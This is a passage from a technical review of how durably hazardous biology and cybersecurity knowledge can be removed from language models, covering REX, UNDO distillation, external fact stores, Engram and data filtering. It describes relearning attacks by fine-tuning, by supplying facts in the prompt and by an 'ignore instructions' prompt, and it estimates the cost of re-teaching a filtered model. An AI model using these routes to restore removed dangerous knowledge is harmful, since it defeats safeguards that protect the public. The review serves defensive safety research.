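To get the paper's headline result of 80%, the researchers put the copies back, fine-tuned the whole model and then deleted the copies again. Text related to the hazardous subject mostly went through the copies during fine-tuning, so much of what the model regained was in the copies they deleted. This is a reasonable way for a company to do its own training before release, and a fair test of whether that training undoes the removal.

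It provides little evidence about what happens after release. Someone who downloads the model doesn't have the copies, so anything that fine-tuning restores stays in the model's weights. The 40% case reproduces this situation, which makes it the most relevant result in the paper for an open-weight release, although Jin and colleagues ran it as a control to show the benefit of attaching the copies. The match is not exact, because outsiders would download a model that had already been through the company's fine-tuning, and the researchers did not fine-tune that model a second time.

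The final score of 63.0% is also almost identical to the model's 62.9% after excision, before RMU. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, scoring 64.3% after excision and 64.6% at the end. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the RMU step and left the excision intact. That would support the case for separation, because the deleted part would have stayed deleted, though it would have contained too little of the hazardous knowledge. But a third model, Gemma 4, ended at 55.7%, well below its 70.2% after excision, so RMU's effect partly survived in that model. Fine-tuning a model after excision alone would test the explanation directly, but the researchers did not do this.

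Jin and colleagues did not test a hostile attempt to recover the knowledge. They had removed the life-science subsets from the fine-tuning data, so the 30 points that came back are unlikely to be new learning. Someone who wanted the knowledge would train on biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and less than 40% would probably survive that.

The table gives the kept shares, calculated from the paper's scores, for all three models and both subjects.

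| Kept share (%) | RMU alone | REX, copies attached | REX, after excision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 13 | 80 | 40 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 3 | 53 | 35 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 36 | 83 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 56 | 103 | 74 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 33 | 89 | 71 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 63 | 79 | 71 |

The 103% means the score fell slightly further during fine-tuning. A high share can also mean a method had removed very little to begin with. For example, NPO lowered Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 76.4%. After fine-tuning, the score was 76.0%, a kept share of 106%.

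In biology, REX's final scores beat those of all the usable alternatives even when fine-tuning came after excision, by 13 points on Qwen3.5, 11 on Intern-S2 and 5 on Gemma 4. In cybersecurity, REX ended at about 36% on all three models, while the best alternative ended at 40.6% on Qwen3.5, 40.1% on Intern-S2 and 35.5% on Gemma 4. The new experts therefore brought no advantage on Gemma 4 under this test.

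### Leaving the old weights behind

With REX, the released model keeps nearly all its old weights and whatever they still contain. Distillation avoids this by training one model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model and then distilled the result into a new network that started with random weights.

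Their first experiment shows why the starting weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a network with random weights to imitate the English-only model. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the English-only model. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the network that started from random weights took about as long as the English-only model. A similar experiment with multiplication and division had the same result.

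The bilingual model had learned to behave exactly as if it knew no Korean, but this was not enough to make the removal durable. An unlearning method that trains only a model's outputs is unlikely to do better, because there are no better outputs to train it toward.

The toy network in which each fact's output is s × w explains the difference. After unlearning, the shared weight s is 0, but each fact's own weight w is still about 0.8. In a fresh student, the w's are near zero. Both networks output zero or close to it for every fact, so training the student to copy the old network's outputs doesn't push its w's up. Fine-tuning that raises s then restores every fact in the old network but none in the student.

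By the same argument from information theory, a fresh student cannot contain more information about a removed answer than the teacher's outputs gave it. But those outputs may reveal more than they seem to. The LessWrong discussion *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes an early experiment that left the teacher intact and removed the unwanted material only from the distillation text. The student learned the unwanted material anyway. The discussion gives the example of a company with data centers in two cities, one of them secret. Even on a harmless sentence about the public one, the teacher gives some probability to the name of the secret city, and the student learns both. The teacher therefore has to unlearn the material before distillation.

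Other work on distillation partly supports this account. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students did not pick up most of the passages that only their teacher had memorized, though an earlier study of machine translation found that students usually do.

Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers, is a complication. In early experiments, this happened only when teacher and student had started from the same weights, which suggested that a fresh start would block hidden traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it can also happen between models with different starting weights, but usually far more weakly. They gave small teachers a preference for an animal. Among students that ended up with a stronger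 preference than any control, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points when student and teacher had begun as the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and order of training data. A preference for an animal is very different from knowledge of a laboratory protocol, so this is only a reason to test fresh students instead of assuming that they are free of hazardous knowledge.

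### The price of a fresh start

Lee and colleagues found that when the teachers were models unlearned by ordinary methods, the fresh students relearned much more slowly than the teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The tests were demanding for such small models. The Korean test used about 8 million tokens, and the researchers tried ten learning rates and counted only the result from the one that restored the most.

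But the fresh student needed as many training steps as the original model had. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × N

N is a random number like those developers use as a new network's starting weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weight to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random amount. Distillation then repairs the damage, using the unlearned model as the teacher.

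Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the damage took longer to repair. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. Getting halfway to that resistance took about 30% of the computing, which Fabien Roger called "brutally expensive" in *distillation robustifies unlearning*. The researchers replied that companies may know faster ways to distill, and that some distill their models anyway, in which case unlearning beforehand adds little computing.

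The results are weaker for hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, but had only enough computing power to distill on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train it. With α = 0.25, the model relearned the WMDP material more slowly than after unlearning alone. It also lost about 5 points on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. With α = 0.6, which had worked on the small models, its MMLU score ended at 25%, no better than guessing. The method may work on large models with enough computing power, but this experiment used too little to test that.

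In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later personal account, Lee concludes that once a model has finished training, robust removal with little compute may be impossible. A network doesn't store each ability separately, so removing one should take more compute the more structure has to change. REX's biology results partly support this, since fine-tuning seems to have reversed RMU, the step that used the least compute. But the excision appears to have lasted, and it took a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining, so Lee's conclusion looks too strong for partial removal.

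Later distillation methods have not settled the matter. *SHRED* (2026) trains a model on an altered version of its own predictions and reports resistance to brief relearning, even though the model keeps its old weights. *DUET* (2026) trains a student to imitate a teacher whose prompt makes it withhold the unwanted knowledge. A further prompt to ignore instructions largely undid the withholding in the teacher but had little effect on the student. That test used questions about Harry Potter and did not involve fine-tuning.

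A developer could also combine REX with distillation, though neither group tried this. Distilling the cleaned-up REX model into a fresh network might leave behind the biology that excision missed.

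## Keeping facts outside the main weights

Every method so far keeps the hazardous knowledge in the network's weights, and the developer tries to make one part of those weights removable. A more literal separation puts facts in an external store that the model reads when needed. A developer can then remove a fact by deleting its entry, without further training.

Giving a model an external store of facts doesn't keep those facts out of its weights. Retrieval-augmented models search a collection of documents and use what they find to predict the next words. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) introduced one called RETRO, which on some datasets matched ordinary models with ten times as many weights. But with retrieval switched off, RETRO still did about as well as an ordinary model, so it must have learned much the same facts in its weights.

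### Hiding facts from training

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to prevent this duplication. Their models are now known as limited-memory language models. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4o marks the facts in a small sample of passages. A smaller model learns from these examples and marks the rest of the training text. Each fact becomes a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769).
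2. The marked text has a lookup before each fact. After "Napoleon was born on" come a query for his birth date, the value that the database returns, and then the original words, "August 15, 1769".
3. The model trains on this text with the usual next-token loss, except that the sum leaves out the returned values.

The loss still includes the date in the original sentence, but the model can copy that date from the returned value just before it. Its error on the date is therefore small, so training does little to make the model memorize it.

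Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced a database of 54.6 million entries. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further. Its model produces a special marker instead of writing out a query, and the search uses the model's hidden state at that point. The stored values can be any short piece of text, and the training loss leaves out the fact in the sentence altogether. One such model, with 360 million weights and a Wikipedia database, answered 21.7% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts. An ordinary model of the same size and training answered 1.3%.

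### What the weights still hold

Both groups tested their models with the database switched off. The table shows the results for Zhao and colleagues' largest model and for the version of Co-LMLM that Feldman and colleagues trained on 90 billion tokens of web text as well as Wikipedia.

| Score (%) | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao, 382M: accuracy of biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
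| Zhao, 382M: completing factual statements | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: accuracy of biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: PopQA, rare entities | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |

The drop in scores when the database is turned off shows how much the models rely on it. Comparing the last column with the first is a better way to judge what the weights hold. On biographies and rare entities, the limited-memory models without their database did about as well as ordinary models, or better. Ordinary models this small memorize few such facts, so there was little for the method to keep out. On the other tests, where ordinary models had learned more, the limited-memory models scored between a quarter and a half lower. The method therefore seems to keep out part of what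 a model would otherwise learn.

Some of the remaining score is probably guesswork. One test item is "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian…", and a model can often complete such a sentence by naming a common profession. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights. The amount may grow with training. Feldman and colleagues' model, with the database off, scored 6.0% on TriviaQA after training on Wikipedia alone and 9.2% after training on web text too.

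These models come closer than most to Karpathy's cognitive core, but they are too small to show whether such a core could reason well. On five tests of language understanding, Zhao and colleagues' largest model averaged 37.8%, compared with 37.7% for an ordinary model and 30.7% for random guessing. Removing facts did no visible harm, but the ordinary model scored only seven points above guessing, so there was little ability to lose.

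### Deleting one person's entry

Both groups also tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned their models on text about all the authors, storing the facts in the database, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. The resulting models were statistically indistinguishable from a model that had never seen those authors. Deletion did not reduce the models' general performance, whereas NPO, the comparison method, did.

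The test conditions were favorable. GPT-4o marked up all of the TOFU text for Zhao and colleagues, so few facts can have gone unmarked. Some TOFU scores also depend on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. Both groups left the looked-up values out of that calculation, so a trace of those values in the weights could have gone unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues' database has an entry recording that Geri Halliwell is famous for the Spice Girls. Given "Geri Halliwell is famous for", the model writes a query with her name and the relation "Famous For". A search program compares the query with the stored entries, finds this one and returns "Spice Girls", which the model copies into its sentence. After a developer deletes the entry, the model still writes the same query, but its answer depends on the entries that are left. The other entries in this table are invented.

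| Closest remaining entry | Lookup returns | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing similar enough | "unknown" | Vague or wrong |
| (Ginger Spice, Member Of, Spice Girls) | "Spice Girls" | Right |
| (Geri Halliwell, Occupation, singer) | "singer" | Different but plausible |

In the second case, the deleted fact comes back through a neighboring entry. In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 12,228 tests on the 382-million-weight model, using the original database and 12 small ones they had built. In each test, they deleted a fact, along with any entries that stated it under other names, and then asked about it with lookups on and with lookups off.

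With lookups on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of tests on the original database and 13.6% of tests on databases that Raeesi and Roed had filled with related entries. Before deletion, it had answered only about 33% of the questions for the filled databases correctly, so it kept roughly two-fifths of its original score. In one case, the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, and the model found "Washington, D.C." in an entry for the government's seat. Their search settings contributed to this, because the program used the closest entry even when nothing passed the usual similarity threshold.

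One suggested remedy is to delete the target entry and every entry close enough to it. This would catch more routes to the answer, but it would also delete harmless facts on the same subject, much as RMU damaged models' knowledge of general virology. Another suggestion is to store all the names for a fact in a single record.

With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests. Raeesi and Roed conclude that its weights behave almost as if they had never seen the facts. That conclusion is probably too strong. In their example of this condition, the lookup returns "unknown", and a model trained to copy lookup results may copy that word even if its weights favor the right answer. When Zhao and colleagues had a model of the same design complete factual statements with no database, it scored 38.5%. Their questions were easier to guess and their scoring was more lenient,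 but the gap is so large that the 0.11% figure probably does not capture everything in the weights.

### A bank of memory weights

A knowledge store can also consist of weights. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Apple in which a small core model works with a large bank of memory blocks, each a set of extra neurons for the core's MLP layers.

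The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, split each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to get 4,096 groups at the third level. Every group at every level has its own block. For a given text, the system finds the best-matching group at each level and adds those three blocks to the core:

weights in use = core + block₁ + block₂ + block₃

In the smallest model, the blocks in use contain about 18 million of the bank's 4.6 billion weights. Only texts on similar topics change a given block, so it retains rare facts, as the sinks in NULLs do.

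Pouransari and colleagues also trained a generic block that the core can use with any text, with the same total size as the matching blocks, to isolate the effect of using matching blocks. The table shows the scores with each. The common-knowledge tests include reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, while the specific-knowledge tests include trivia and school science.

| Core / bank (weights) | Common knowledge, generic → matching (%) | Specific knowledge, generic → matching (%) |
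|---|---|---|
| 160M / 4.6B | 47.9 → 48.7 | 35.7 → 40.3 |
| 410M / 12.7B | 55.5 → 56.1 | 41.8 → 45.9 |
| 1.4B / 21.1B | 64.4 → 64.5 | 51.3 → 54.9 |

The matching blocks improved specific knowledge by about 4 points and common knowledge by less than one, so the bank specializes in facts. But most of the specific-knowledge score remained without them. The core learns from every document, and nothing in this design keeps facts out of it. The cores in the table had also trained on 1.1 trillion tokens before they got a memory bank. When the researchers trained the smallest core and its bank together from the beginning, the matching blocks added 5.8 points instead of 4.6, but the scores with and without them were both lower.

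In the test closest to deletion, the 410-million-weight model was asked for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. Blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank cut its accuracy from 70% to 20%. This is a much cleaner removal than the averages suggest, but it depends on the answers not also being stored in the core. Pouransari and colleagues also added memories to Meta's already trained Llama 3.2 1B. It scored 96.6% on the same task with and without them, so deleting its memory bank would not have removed this knowledge.

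### A lookup table for short phrases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has tested a store in much larger models. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that a transformer spends several layers working out what a common phrase refers to. In one ordinary model, the hidden state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first stands for a country, then for a title, and only in the sixth layer for Diana herself. Their module, Engram, gets information about such phrases from a table instead:

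1. At each token, take the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. At the end of the example, these would be roughly "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
2. Turn each phrase into row numbers with a fixed formula, called a hash. There are nearly a quadrillion possible three-token phrases, so many have to share a row. Engram uses eight hashes for each phrase length, which makes it unlikely that two phrases will share all their rows.
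3. Join the rows into one list of numbers, e, and calculate from it a key k and a value v.
4. Compare the key with the current hidden state h to get a gate α between 0 and 1, then add α · v, after some light processing, to the hidden state.

The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where norm rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, d is its length, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the table has little effect.

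The main model has 26.7 billion weights, 5.7 billion of them in the table, and uses Engram in two of its 30 layers. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Engram raised the MMLU score from 57.4% to 60.4%. The gain was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. The researchers think the table frees the early layers for other work. These results give some support to the claim that a model reasons better when it doesn't have to reconstruct facts.

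Cheng and colleagues then switched off the table in the trained model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its original score, and it kept the least on TriviaQA. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt, it kept 81% to 93%. This is the sharpest division any study here reports in a model of this size. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

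The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. The model had always trained with the table, so it may never have learned to recognize "Princess of Wales" without it. If it can't recognize Diana when the table is off, it can't use the facts about her in its later layers, even if they are intact. The loss would then be a kind of suppression, and fine-tuning might reverse it by teaching the early layers to recognize names. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching off the table puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, which can add noise on tasks that mix several abilities. They therefore concentrated on the two extremes, factual knowledge and reading comprehension, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning.

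Engram also makes it difficult to delete a chosen subject, because its rows belong to phrases. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *EngramEdit* when they changed facts by editing only the table. A simple method, fine-tuning the table entries used at the subject's name, succeeded for 99.0% of edits on the original wording but only 59.1% on new wordings, which often used other rows. Rows for short or common phrases also affect many unrelated texts. EngramEdit therefore generates several wordings of each fact and calculates one joint change to all the rows they use, with smaller changes to rows for common phrases. This raised success on new wordings to 97.0% and barely affected other facts.

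These results show that the table can control the model's answers, but not that it held the original fact, since Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed even where the fact isn't stored. Cai and colleagues replaced facts but didn't try to remove any. Their work still matters in practice because they report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next already use this kind of memory.

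### What stays in the core

After a developer deletes a store, the core still holds whatever it learned. With hierarchical memories and Engram, this can include any fact in the training text, because the core trains on all of it. Limited-memory models do better, but only for facts that the marking step catches. To discard badly formed lookups, Zhao and colleagues removed the least predictable tenth from their examples, then trained a smaller model on the rest to mark the main text. The smaller model may therefore have failed to mark some unusual facts, which the main model would have learned in its weights as usual. The core can also infer some deleted facts from other facts.

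Procedures are a bigger gap, because an entry with an entity, a relation and a value can hold a date or a melting point but not the judgment needed to rescue a failed experiment. Zhao and colleagues say that their method covers only part of factual knowledge, and that storing anything beyond such entries is still a challenge. Feldman and colleagues allow free text but mark the shortest passage that answers a question, which again favors isolated facts. Apple's memory blocks are less limited, since they learn whatever helps to predict text on a topic.

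Even a core that lacks the facts must have learned which ones to look up. When Zhao and colleagues' model writes about a footballer, it looks up his position, club and debut date. A model trained in the same way on laboratory papers might not store the temperature for a procedure, but it would have learned that temperature matters. This general understanding of a field is part of what makes an expert useful, and deleting entries does not remove it.

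None of these studies included a relearning test or tested hazardous knowledge. The limited-memory models are the most likely to resist relearning, because their training kept at least some of the facts out of the weights. Apple's cores should relearn quickly, since they had already trained on the same documents. Engram's result is the hardest to predict, and a relearning test would show whether its facts are stored in the table.

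### Who controls the store

Deleting a separate database is easy, but so is replacing it. Feldman and colleagues built a second database for their model, with 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and the web instead of 240 million from Wikipedia alone. With this database, the model predicted web text much better without any change to its weights. To add new documents, someone only has to mark the facts in them and run the documents through the model once. Anyone who kept a complete copy of the original database could reconnect it.

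Memory made of weights takes more work. Pouransari and colleagues added a memory bank to Google's Gemma 3 270M without changing the model's own weights, and the model's accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 1.7% to 49.2%. They trained the bank on 1.1 trillion tokens. Few outsiders could afford that much training, though a bank for one subject would presumably need far less.

A company that hosts its model controls the store, although durable removal matters least for hosted models. It can delete an entry as soon as a fact turns out to be dangerous, whereas a developer using GRAM or SGTM has to choose the removable subjects before pretraining. The company can also give vetted scientists a fuller version of the store than it gives the public.

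Once a developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can choose which database to attach. The developer can leave hazardous entries out of the published database but cannot stop others from adding them back. They would still have to find the facts, but with a limited-memory model they would not need to do any fine-tuning.

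## Whether knowledge that was never there stays away

When a developer leaves hazardous documents out of the training data, the model never learns their contents, so there is nothing to remove. Deleting a separate knowledge store could at best match this result. Filtered models are therefore a fair test of the argument from re-acquisition, that a model able to learn, read and reason can regain missing knowledge through each of those abilities. If they regain it easily, deleting even a perfectly separated store would not keep the knowledge away.

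### How long a filter lasts

O'Brien and colleagues ran the main test on language models, using a two-stage filter on the training data. They first used Llama 3.3 70B to list technical terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set, and a simple search flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training took, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

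They then ran their relearning test on the filtered models, which have 6.9 billion weights. The test lasted 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens, or two passes over the same 24,453 papers. They also ran it on models treated with Circuit Breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles the processing of hazardous text, much as RMU does. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the Circuit Breaking models. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid Circuit Breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, as a defender of separation would expect.

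O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps of fine-tuning a lot, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The fine-tuning used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as pretraining.

A model can also score higher after fine-tuning without having learned the facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology papers, hoping to make them even harder to re-teach. The training often raised the models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit weaknesses in the questions.

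*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested a filter that hides individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medical text as a standard model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With a document filter, it was about as good as one trained with 1/30 of the computing. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models, as did GRAM.

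Restoring the largest model's medical ability to normal took 13 times as many tokens after word-level filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for their document filter, though the two studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery. A document filter will also usually keep the many ordinary documents that mention medicine in passing.

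### When a filter removes too little

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic with much weaker results. A classifier scored each training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers discarded those above a threshold. In a medium-sized model, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because guessing scores 25%:

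(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on harmless tests, but on hazardous ones the model kept two-thirds of its small margin over guessing. Because the model knew so little before filtering, we can't infer from it how much a filter would remove from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

They also found it hard to tell in advance whether a classifier would make a good filter. One based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of several at sorting test documents that language models had written. But when the researchers used it as a second check on real training documents, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filter.

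OpenAI got a similar result with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI removed known hazardous material from the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The larger model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not cut in the same way.

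Repetition probably explains part of this. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer drops half of all documents at random, the chance of losing all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. To keep a model from learning a fact, a filter has to catch nearly every document that states it, so filtering is the best case for separation only when it is thorough.

### Protein models that relearned for 80 dollars

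A thorough filter is easier to build for proteins than for text, because public databases label each protein with the organism it comes from. Protein language models train on the chains of amino acids that make up proteins, much as chatbots train on text. The developer hides some of the amino acids, and the model learns to fill them in. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

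In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with a widely used design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely related to them from the training data. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins but about as good at predicting others.

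The filter did more damage in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predicted and observed effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models. In models trained with a slightly looser filter, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral mutations, the two gains were almost identical. These are averages, and the results differed widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the filter had reduced the largest model's accuracy on mutations.

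Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the computing needed, in units of 10¹⁸ operations, for the filtered models to match unfiltered ones of the same size. The costs are based on a rental price of $4 an hour for an H100, a common AI chip.

| Weights | Predicting hidden amino acids | Predicting mutation effects | Highest cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
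| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.15 | under 1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | under 0.15 | about 1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.6–1.2 | about 15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 4.8–7.1 | 79 |

Fine-tuning even the largest model took less than 0.5% as many tokens as it had seen in pretraining. This made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was far smaller than the viral ability they regained.

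Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising compute requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. This is possible, but the last row gives it little support. Processing a token takes 4.1 times as much compute on the largest model as on the next largest. Multiplying the smaller model's 4.1–4.6 by that factor gives 17–19, which is within the larger model's range. The larger model may therefore have needed no more data, only more compute per token, and pretraining also takes more compute per token at that size.

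In the study of word-level filtering, by contrast, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computing to recover. The two results may be compatible, because Maiwald and colleagues trained every size on the same 315 billion tokens, whereas larger models in the other study were trained on more data. The amount of fine-tuning needed can rise with model size and still fall as a share of pretraining if pretraining grows faster.

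### Why language models may differ

Protein models are probably an easy case for relearning. The missing data consists of sequences that anyone can download, already in the form the model trains on. Maiwald and colleagues could fine-tune on exactly what they had left out, and they did not count the effort of finding it. Someone re-teaching a language model would first have to find and check the documents, and do without any that are secret.

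The two kinds of model also have to relearn different things. Related viral proteins resemble one another, so a model trained on some members of a family learns a pattern that applies to the rest. Many practical details in biology follow no such pattern. If only one paper reports the temperature at which a procedure works, a model will not learn it from papers about other procedures, however many it reads.

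The cost of computing may differ less. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50, and say that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. They read the study as showing that up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models withstood that many steps. Both accounts can be true if the score rises slowly throughout the run, but they give very different impressions of how well the safeguard works.

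### What re-teaching costs

A common rule estimates the computing for any training run:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, a weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as much work again, which makes six operations in all. For a model with 8 billion weights and 300 million tokens of text, this gives

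6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the run takes about 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, and costs about $40 at the same hourly price. A model with 400 billion weights would need 50 times as much computing, which would cost about $2,000. A mixture-of-experts model of that size would cost less, because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

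These figures cover one successful run on ready-to-use data. They leave out failed attempts and hold only if 300 million tokens are enough.

The largest omission is the data, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the main obstacle. They estimate that it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time, based on WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to make. That comparison probably overstates the expense, because much of the WMDP money went into writing test questions, while the forget set consists of existing papers. However, WMDP avoids the most dangerous material, which would be harder to find and check. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result of training on it.

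The other omission is the skill needed to re-teach a model. Maiwald and colleagues note that some of the people who might want to do this cannot currently fine-tune a model. That obstacle is likely to shrink as AI coding agents do more of the work. But judging whether a biology paper is correct takes a different kind of expertise, and a filtered model would be little help with it.

### Facts supplied at run time

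Someone who has the facts may be able to put them in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Models with Circuit Breaking did badly even with the abstract, as unlearned models often do.

Combining the two defenses therefore protected against fine-tuning alone and prompts alone. No model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract with the questions. Filtering had kept the facts out of the model, but only a post-hoc edit stopped it from using them when they appeared in the prompt, and fine-tuning can undo such edits.

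The test was easy, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. A real project would involve finding many sources, noticing where they conflict and filling the gaps. The study by Wallace and colleagues comes closer to this. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars might achieve. The researchers used reinforcement learning and gave the model access to a web browser.

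The training substantially improved biology scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model no longer refusing to answer and being able to look things up. The result supports the re-acquisition argument, but the study does not measure how much browsing alone would restore after a strict filter, because OpenAI had only thinned out much of the biology data.

Even with browsing and training on examples made for the task, the model did worse than human specialists at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On average, the fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached the "High" risk level in either field. Models have improved greatly since, so these scores are more useful for showing what browsing adds than for judging current risk.

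O'Brien and colleagues partly defend filtering by arguing that if the facts are easy to find online, a person could search for them without a model, so the model adds little. This argument is less convincing for a novice, who may not know what to search for or which of two conflicting protocols to trust. A model that has learned general biology can help with both.

In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the lead researcher of the filtering study writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. O'Brien argues that a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about hazardous facts in its prompt, and that this will take new science, not just more of the known techniques.

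### Working out what the filter removed

A model may also infer missing facts from documents that the filter let through. Suppose one document places an unnamed city about 340 kilometers from London, another places it 260 from Brussels, and a third places it 1,050 from Madrid. A filter that removed every document containing the name "Paris" would miss all three, but someone who had read them all could work out that the city is Paris.

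*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference from their training data. In five tasks, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples that each gave only indirect evidence about a hidden fact or rule. The models could then state the hidden information and use it in new tasks, without writing out any reasoning. In some cases, fine-tuning worked even when putting the same examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may grow as models improve.

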